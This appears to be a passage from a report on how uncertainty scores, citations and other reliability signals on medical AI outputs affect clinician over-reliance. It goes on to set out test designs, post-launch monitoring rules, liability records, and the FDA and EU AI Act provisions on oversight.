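In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to the wrong classifications (40%).

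That total combines the high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty errors, so it doesn't show whether low uncertainty scores encouraged agreement. The study also had no comparison group without scores. The result does show that an uncertainty score is not enough to stop experts from accepting wrong outputs.

The researchers then showed the experts which parts of each image had made the model uncertain, and asked whether this changed their confidence in the classification. For errors with high uncertainty, confidence tended to fall. For errors with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in four of the 15 responses. In all four, the expert said the explanation matched her doubts. Wang and colleagues present this as a partial defence of the explanations. But the experts had become more confident in a wrong answer, perhaps because the model seemed to have accounted for their doubts.

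The clearest evidence comes from a study of citations, which clinicians can use as a signal of how far to rely on an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language-model system that looks up medical texts and cites them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

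Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the citations helped show when CORA was likely to be right. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. So 15 of the 17 right answers they gave up were in decisions where a citation seemed to support CORA. As in the worked example, decisions were better on average, and the remaining harm was concentrated where the signal was reassuring.

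The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the harm. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated them more generously. The researchers also didn't vary citation quality, and 48 decisions are too few to estimate rates precisely.

Two studies of people outside medicine gave mixed results. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants' misuse rate was 41.3% with an overconfident AI and 28.2% with a well-calibrated one. Only 26% of those who saw the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), displaying the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and performance did not improve. The second result doesn't rule out the mechanism, because average over-reliance can fall even while people miss more of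 the AI's confident errors, as the first worked example shows.

A signal can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

### Tests of AI advice in general

In other experiments, clinicians receive some wrong advice from an AI, with no indication of how reliable each output is. These experiments show how easily wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but not whether a signal would make them more or less likely to be misled.

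In an experiment from 2020 to 2022, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then three times with results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had made up. The researchers made 12 of the 90 results wrong and told the radiologists that each program had an AUC above 0.85. The analysis covers five radiologists because a sixth doubted the cover story.

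The sham AI wrongly labelled four cancers normal. Radiologists failed to recommend follow-up for 2.7% of these cancers without AI, and for 20.7% to 33.0% with it. For the eight X-rays that the sham AI wrongly labelled abnormal, unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. Because the radiologists read the same images with and without AI, the difficulty of the images can't explain these changes. But four cancers and five readers give only 20 readings per session, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

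Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees whether they would refer children for an autism evaluation, based on the children's medical notes. For half of the cases, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a decision, but showed no probability. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the suggestion was correct (20 of 32) and 40.0% when it was wrong (4 of 10). Their average confidence was about the same in both cases, at 1.31 and 1.40 respectively on a scale from 0 to 2.

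When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were wrong in all four of their decisions, whereas fully trained clinicians were right in four of six. These numbers are tiny, and all ten decisions concerned the same two children, whose cases may simply have been hard. For one child, participants were right in two of six decisions with the software and three of six without it.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, on chest X-rays in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis were right 64% of the time when the AI was right and 27% when it was wrong. Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the images, since physicians who saw them without AI were right on 45% of those the AI got right and only 24% of those it got wrong. The AI's wrong advice did not visibly lower physicians' accuracy,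 so the gap alone is not evidence of misplaced trust.

A signal can do the most harm when clinicians would easily have caught the AI's confident errors themselves. In the sham experiment, radiologists working alone rarely missed the four cancers that the AI labeled normal. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, however, physicians were already inaccurate on the images the AI got wrong, so a signal could not lower their accuracy much further.

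AI advice can make clinicians more confident without changing their decisions. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents read mammograms of 223 breasts. The residents gave each breast a BI-RADS category, from 1 for a normal image to 5 for an image that strongly suggests cancer. Four weeks later, they read the images again, this time seeing their first answers and an AI's level of suspicion.

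The residents changed the category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 83.4% of these they said it was because they trusted the AI over their first judgement. The share of readings with high confidence rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The AI may still have helped in the cases that matter most, because the residents recognised 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, up from 72.0%. There was no second reading without AI, so some of these changes may have come from seeing the images twice.

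In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians also became significantly more confident with AI, but not significantly more accurate. Higher confidence could make errors harder to correct. When the residents' initial confidence was 5 out of 5, they later changed the category in 3.6% of readings, compared with 27.0% when it was 2. Confidence from an AI may have the same effect, though neither study tested this.

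### Errors that several systems share

A hospital that runs a second AI to find confident errors can treat agreement between the two as a sign of reliability only if they make different mistakes. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 32 real patient cases, most of them orthopaedic with X-rays. Experienced clinicians had picked cases with a feature they expected to mislead a system that relied on familiar patterns.

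All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. If their failures had been unrelated, about six shared failures would be expected from their individual pass rates. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. No system said it was unsure, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case that it failed.

In seven of the 11 multiple-choice cases, at least five of the seven systems chose the same wrong option. A signal that marked an answer as reliable when five systems agreed would have marked all seven of these wrong answers as reliable. Checking for agreement might still help in other cases. For a woman with a painful knee replacement, all seven systems failed, but those that diagnosed a fracture placed it in different bones, which should have made a reader suspicious.

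The cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rates are weak evidence of everyday performance. Sharma and colleagues also had no comparison group of physicians. An "agreed" label on these answers would do little harm if physicians would have made the same mistakes, but it could do a great deal if they would have spotted the second hip fracture.

### Changes in patients, equipment or software

Override records and regional rates can also lead clinicians to check less where the AI has done well. Override rates can fall because clinicians have stopped checking. The oncologists who saw uncertainty maps made half as many changes in low-uncertainty voxels. If the hospital's patients, scanners or software then change, the AI may start making errors in the places clinicians have learned to skip.

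Suppose a new scanner triples the errors among the 850 reliable outputs, from 30 to 90. If clinicians still catch 20% of them, the errors they miss rise from 24 to 72. Leaving aside any correct outputs they reject, their override rate rises from 0.7% to 2.1%. A display reading "colleagues rejected 2% of outputs like this" would still look like an endorsement, although more than one output in ten is now wrong.

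A measured error rate is better but can be slow to show a change. If the display averages the last 1,000 reliable outputs, and only 100 of them came from the new scanner, the rate rises only from 3.5% to 4.2%. A separate count for the new scanner would show the problem sooner.

A model's uncertainty score may not rise when the patients change. Wang and colleagues tested a common score called entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible labels. Entropy had an AUC of 0.386 for distinguishing retinal scans of diseases the model wasn't trained on from scans of familiar diseases. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model tended to be more certain about the unfamiliar diseases. Entropy worked well on images of unfamiliar bone marrow cells, with an AUC of 0.884, so a hospital can't assume that it will work or that it will fail.

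Clinicians may not know when they are using a tool outside the conditions in which it was tested. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes physicians who trusted a colon-outlining tool that had been tested on only three imaging machines. They were probably unaware of its limits. This is an anecdote from a research group, with no count of how often the tool was wrong.

### Possible remedies

Having clinicians record their own reading before they see the AI output doesn't reliably prevent over-trust. The physicians in the CORA study answered first, but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when the citations seemed to support a wrong one. The mammography residents also read first, and 37.0% of their category changes moved away from the experts' verdict. Neither study had a group that saw the AI output immediately, so reading first may have helped somewhat.

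People who are already confident in their own judgment are probably less likely to follow the model when it is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42%. But confident people who are wrong will also resist good advice.

A first reading also shows the hospital where the clinician and the AI disagree, so a colleague could review those cases. The CORA study had 144 decisions in which the citations seemed supportive and only the physician or only CORA had been right. The physician was right in 23 of them, so a colleague would have to review about six such disagreements to find one in which the physician should have kept the original answer.

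The hospital could also display the error rate among outputs labelled "reliable". In the first worked example, the label would become "30 of 850 outputs like this were wrong". No experiment appears to have tested this on clinicians. It should help people who take "reliable" to mean "always right", and people seem to need the information, since so few noticed that an AI was overconfident. But seeing a rate as low as 3.5% could lead clinicians to check even less. Adding "and clinicians missed 24 of the 30" might prevent that.

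The technical evidence for flagging unfamiliar inputs is stronger. Wang and colleagues developed a measure of how well software can reconstruct an image from the features the model extracted, weighted toward the parts that matter most for the prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. On the retinal scans with unseen diseases, where entropy failed, this measure had an AUC of 0.977.

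In the second worked example, if such a flag moved 20 of the 50 confident errors to the doubtful group and catch rates stayed the same, misses would fall from 45 to 31. But the new measure was almost as good at picking out retinal scans from another source that showed familiar diseases (0.961). After a change of scanner, it might flag nearly everything, including correct outputs, and clinicians would soon ignore it. It also can't be expected to catch the model's errors on images that resemble its training images.

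Extra visual information has had mixed results when the AI is wrong. Solomon and colleagues showed physicians four confirmed examples of the AI's suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's X-ray. On images the AI got wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with or without the examples. In the sham experiment, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when its positive results came with a box around the suspicious area, and 33.0% when they came without one. The cancers that the AI missed had no box, so the boxes may have helped by leaving radiologists more time for the other images. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

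Practice on confident errors could raise the share that clinicians catch. A clinician in the first example might read 142 reliable outputs before she notices an error, so she learns very little from ordinary work about what such errors look like. With a training set, she could study 20 in an afternoon. In the second example, raising the catch rate for errors in reliable outputs from 20% to 40% would cut misses from 45 to 35, which is fewer than with no signal.

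The evidence that practice works is indirect. The trained clinicians in the autism study resisted wrong suggestions better than the trainees did, but very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues followed deliberately wrong advice. General experience may therefore be a poor substitute for practice on the specific AI's mistakes. Training would also have to include outputs that are both confident and correct, or clinicians might learn to reject everything.

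Finally, the hospital could mark only the doubtful outputs. If clinicians then checked the unmarked outputs as carefully as before, misses would fall to 19 in the first example and 25 in the second, the lowest totals of any option here. But clinicians may learn to assume that unmarked outputs are correct, and the missing warning would then have the same effect as a "reliable" label.

An experiment with a related design suggests that clinicians do read meaning into the absence of a signal. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld some of its predictions and left those decisions to clinicians. This prevented some of the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that there was nothing to find. The harm appeared only in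 clinicians who were new to AI, so a hospital that marks only uncertain outputs should explain what an unmarked output means before clinicians start using the system.

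## Testing a signal and monitoring it in use

A signal can pass every check on past outputs and still lead clinicians to miss more of the wrong outputs it marks as reliable, because the harm depends on how they respond to it. A hospital therefore has to test the signal with clinicians before relying on it. The test should compare clinicians' decisions when they see the AI output alone with their decisions when they also see the signal, and report the results for those wrong outputs separately.

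### A test with four cells

The design that Bernstein and colleagues proposed for error rates would work for any signal. With a few additions, the steps are:

1. Choose past cases with known outcomes, and run the current software on them to get an output and a signal for each.
2. Split the radiologists at random into two groups. One group starts with the AI output alone, and the other starts with the output plus the signal.
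3. For each case, the radiologist records her own reading, looks at the display, and then records a final decision.
4. After a washout period of at least 30 days, each group reads the same cases with the other display.
5. Sort the final decisions into four cells, by whether the AI was right or wrong and whether the signal was reassuring or a warning.

Varying the order in which clinicians work with and without the signal separates its effect from that of practice. Practice probably explains much of the 45% fall in editing time in the study of rectal cancer outlines.

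The washout period helps radiologists forget the images, but they may still remember what they learned about the signal. A radiologist who became less vigilant because of the signal in the first session may stay that way in the second. The hospital should therefore also compare the two groups on their first sessions alone, which is less precise but avoids this problem.

A reassuring signal is one that supports accepting the output. If the signal is a number, the hospital has to choose the cut-off between reassuring and warning before the test. Otherwise, an analyst could later pick a cut-off that hides the harm. Readings made without the signal go into the same four cells, according to what the signal would have shown.

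The table continues the earlier example, in which an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans and the signal marks 850 outputs as reliable. The figures for correct AI outputs are new:

| Cell | Scans | Right decisions, output alone | Right decisions, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, signal reassuring | 820 | 779 (95%) | 804 (98%) |
| AI right, signal warning | 80 | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| AI wrong, signal reassuring | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 (20%) |
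| AI wrong, signal warning | 70 | 42 (60%) | 63 (90%) |
| All scans | 1,000 | 915 (91.5%) | 945 (94.5%) |

Average accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, although radiologists now catch only a fifth of the confident errors instead of three-fifths. That drop lowers the average by only 1.2 points because confident errors occur in 3% of the scans.

The radiologist's stated trust and satisfaction would probably rise too, because the signal supports her decision on most scans and may save her time. When she misses an error the AI made with high confidence, she doesn't find out during the test, so the miss can't affect her rating.

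### Adding more confident errors

A test on 200 ordinary scans would include only about six confident errors, too few to measure the signal's effect precisely. If the signal's effect on the share of readers who catch an error has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across cases, the margin of error for the average effect is about 31 points with six cases and about 8 points with 60. Differences between readers would widen both margins.

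To find 60 confident errors at a rate of 3%, the hospital would have to search about 2,000 past cases. It could then build a test set of 400:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal reassuring | 220 | 60 |
| Signal warning | 60 | 60 |

Because of this enrichment, 21% of the reassuring signals in the test set accompany a wrong output, compared with 3.5% in ordinary work. Radiologists who notice this will check more carefully than usual, and the test will understate the harm. The hospital can reduce the problem by withholding the test answers until both sessions are over. It can also start the session that includes the signal with a practice set that has the ordinary proportion of errors and comes with answers, so that radiologists learn how reliable the signal normally is. Telling them about the extra errors beforehand would make them more cautious, so an ethics committee may need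 to approve telling them later.

The average accuracy on an enriched set has no direct meaning for ordinary practice. To estimate ordinary accuracy, the hospital multiplies the accuracy in each cell by that cell's normal share of cases:

0.82 × 98% + 0.08 × 90% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.07 × 90% = 94.5%

For the statistical analysis, Bernstein and colleagues suggest a generalized linear mixed model, which can account for differences in reader accuracy and case difficulty. The hospital should also report missed disease and false alarms separately.

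The hospital should decide in advance how large a fall it will accept in the "wrong and reassuring" cell. Suppose the limit is 10 points and the margin of error is 8. An observed fall of 1 point would pass, because the true fall is probably no more than 9, but an observed fall of 5 would not, because the true fall could be 13. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a large harm.

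### Measures of appropriate reliance

The four cells show whether the final decisions were right, but not whether the AI changed them. Two further measures use the reading that the radiologist recorded first. Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians who were wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often clinicians who were right resist wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice / all wrong answers followed by right advice

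relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice / all right answers followed by wrong advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues calculated both for 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw an AI's rating and could change the answer. The researchers made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen lesions and told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate overall.

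| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10.04%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

Relative AI reliance was 10.04%, and relative self-reliance was 85.6%. The two figures have to be read together, because a dermatologist who never changed an answer would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. These dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice and only 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice, so these figures are no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. A finer measure of how far they moved towards the AI's rating did show more movement when the advice was correct, but the difference was very small.

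Part of the imbalance comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or between 1 and 40 for a benign one, and counted the middle of the scale as wrong. For a malignant lesion, a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 after wrong advice went from right to wrong by moving 7 points, while one who started at 30 had to move 31 points after right advice to go from wrong to right. A hospital can avoid this by recording the actual decision, such as whether to do a biopsy.

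The study also shows how an average can hide harm. The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point after they saw the AI's advice. It rose by 3 points when the advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong. The average still rose because the advice was right almost four times as often as it was wrong. The harm came from the AI's advice, and the study didn't test a reliability signal. The AI's ratings differed in how confident they appeared, but the researchers varied this at random.

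Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were better at accepting its correct advice but worse at resisting its wrong advice. Because higher trust could reflect either change, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to decide whether a signal passes testing.

To judge a signal, the hospital should calculate both measures separately for reassuring and warning signals. In the CORA study, for example, relative self-reliance was 65% overall, but 92% when no citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer and 35% when at least one did.

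Neither measure covers cases where the clinician and the AI are both wrong at first. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the clinician was also wrong at first in 546 of the 1,115 decisions with wrong AI advice. A good warning might prompt a clinician to look again and correct some of these errors, so the decisions in the four cells should remain the main result.

### Monitoring after the launch

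A signal that passes the test can become misleading when the software, patients or equipment change. The FDA warns in draft guidance that changes in the systems supplying an AI's inputs can affect its performance without users noticing. The agency also lets manufacturers get advance authorization for a plan of future modifications, which they can then make without another submission. A hospital could receive a new version that regulators have not reviewed separately, so its contract with the vendor should require notice of every update.

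The next table suggests some monitoring rules for the signal in the example. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital should choose its own before the launch:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before a software update goes live | Rerun past cases with known outcomes, recalculate the displayed rates, and hide the old rates until the new ones are ready |
| Every week | Check the share of outputs marked reliable, and investigate if it moves far from 85% |
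| Every three months | Review 300 randomly chosen outputs that were marked reliable and that radiologists accepted, and a sample of overrides |
| If 16 or more of the 300 accepted outputs were wrong | Withdraw the signal that day |
| If a confident error seriously harms a patient | Look for similar past cases, and suspend the signal for that kind of case until the review is finished |

The weekly check doesn't need outcome data, so it can give an early warning, but the share of outputs marked reliable can stay at 85% while more of those outputs are wrong. The three-monthly audit checks directly for this rise in errors. It has to include accepted outputs because a confident error that everyone accepts does not appear in the override record.

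The limit of 16 follows from the example. Radiologists accept 828 of the 850 reassuring outputs, of which 24 (2.9%) are wrong, so an audit of 300 should find about nine errors. If the error rate stayed the same, only 1% to 2% of audits would find 16 or more. If a new scanner tripled the AI's errors among the reassuring outputs, 8.8% of the accepted ones would be wrong. An audit of outputs produced after the change would then find about 26 errors and almost certainly exceed the limit. An audit that included only a few scans from the new scanner could miss the change, which is another reason to count new equipment separately.

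At five minutes per case, reviewing 300 outputs takes 25 hours. A reviewer who rereads the same images may also make the same mistakes as the first radiologist and the AI. The hospital should therefore update the results when later diagnoses or biopsies become available.

The audit can also show whether radiologists are becoming less careful. If they correctly overrode 6 confident errors per 1,000 scans and accepted 24, they caught 20% of the confident errors. The hospital can compare this with the catch rate in the original test, and a fall is a reason to act even if the AI's error rate hasn't changed.

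The hospital should keep a list of every confident error it discovers, including those found through complaints or later scans. The list will be incomplete, so the hospital can't use it to calculate a reliable error rate, but several errors of the same kind may reveal a problem that a random sample of 300 would miss.

Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the signal without waiting for a committee. The hospital should tell radiologists when this happens, or they may take the missing warnings as reassurance. Whether to keep the AI output is a separate decision. If the test showed that radiologists did well with the output alone, the hospital could go back to showing only that. If the AI has become much less accurate, the hospital should switch off the output too.

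### Error rates in court

Signals may also affect who gets the blame for a missed diagnosis. A team from Brown University and other institutions ran two experiments, with 652 and 682 people acting as jurors, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* (2025). Participants read about a radiologist on trial for missing a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the story. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

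| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that its false omission rate was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. In the brain bleed case, telling them the error rate removed this difference. A false discovery rate of 50% suggests that rejecting a flag can be reasonable, while a false omission rate of 1% suggests that the bleed was hard to see, since even an AI that rarely misses one had missed it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, lead author Michael Bernstein gives a broader explanation: he thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything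 right and become more sympathetic when they learn that it doesn't.

The evidence for the cancer case is weaker. Disclosure lowered the share who sided with the patient by 7.1 percentage points when the AI had missed the cancer and by 5.6 when the AI had found it. With about 136 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The participants also read a short story, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The experiments measured blame, so they don't show that displaying error rates makes radiologists more accurate.

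They do give hospitals a practical reason to record exactly what the radiologist saw. If an error rate can change a verdict, the court needs the rate that was on the screen that day, which may be impossible to reconstruct after an update. For each case, the hospital should store:

- the AI output and the exact number, colour or wording of the signal
- the software version, and the date and patient group of any displayed rate
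- the time when the signal appeared and, if possible, whether the radiologist opened it
- her reading before she saw the AI output, and her final decision

The definition of the rate also matters. Jurors who heard a false discovery rate calculated with the wrong denominator, as in the earlier Mirai example, might think the radiologist had ignored a very reliable flag.

Recording the first reading may help the radiologist in court. In a later experiment, jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the image only once, after seeing the AI result, than if they had read it both before and after. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that hospitals have to weigh this protection against the extra reading time.

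A detailed record can also count against a radiologist, for instance by showing that she ignored a warning. But without it, the hospital can't sort decisions into the four cells or tell whether the signal contributed to an error.

### What the US rules say

US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that it doesn't analyse medical images. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software interpreting the clinical relevance of an image therefore remains a device. This clearly covers an AI that reads prostate MRI scans. A hospital that writes its own program to convert a vendor's image score into a cancer risk should get legal advice on whether the rule covers that program too.

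Another criterion is that the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, along with its intended users, patients and inputs. The law firm Katten adds that the software should give relevant information about the patient and point out what is known and unknown. These recommendations are for developers who want to keep their software outside device regulation, so they don't apply directly to most imaging AI.

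For AI that is a medical device, the main document on what to tell users is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. The FDA has made finalizing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft recommends that manufacturers give users important information at the right time and place, which can include on-screen messages. If users can adjust heatmaps, quality indicators or alert thresholds, manufacturers should tell the FDA how these settings could affect decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft also has appendices on usability testing, labelling and model cards, which are short summaries of a model.

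Neither FDA document is binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. They therefore largely decide whether to use a score, an error rate or a phrase, but they have to convince the FDA that the device is safe and effective.

The rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper to gather views on testing and monitoring medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). The paper creates no new requirements. One possibility is to test whether a device explains its uncertainty, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*.

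### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make each system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe the measures for human oversight.

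Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, so it applies to most imaging AI.

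Neither article requires a confidence score, a false omission rate or any other particular signal beside each output. A provider could state the system's overall accuracy in the instructions and show no signal on the screen, as long as users can still interpret the output properly. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of wrong outputs that the people overseeing the system must catch, so the provider or hospital has to choose that minimum and test for it.
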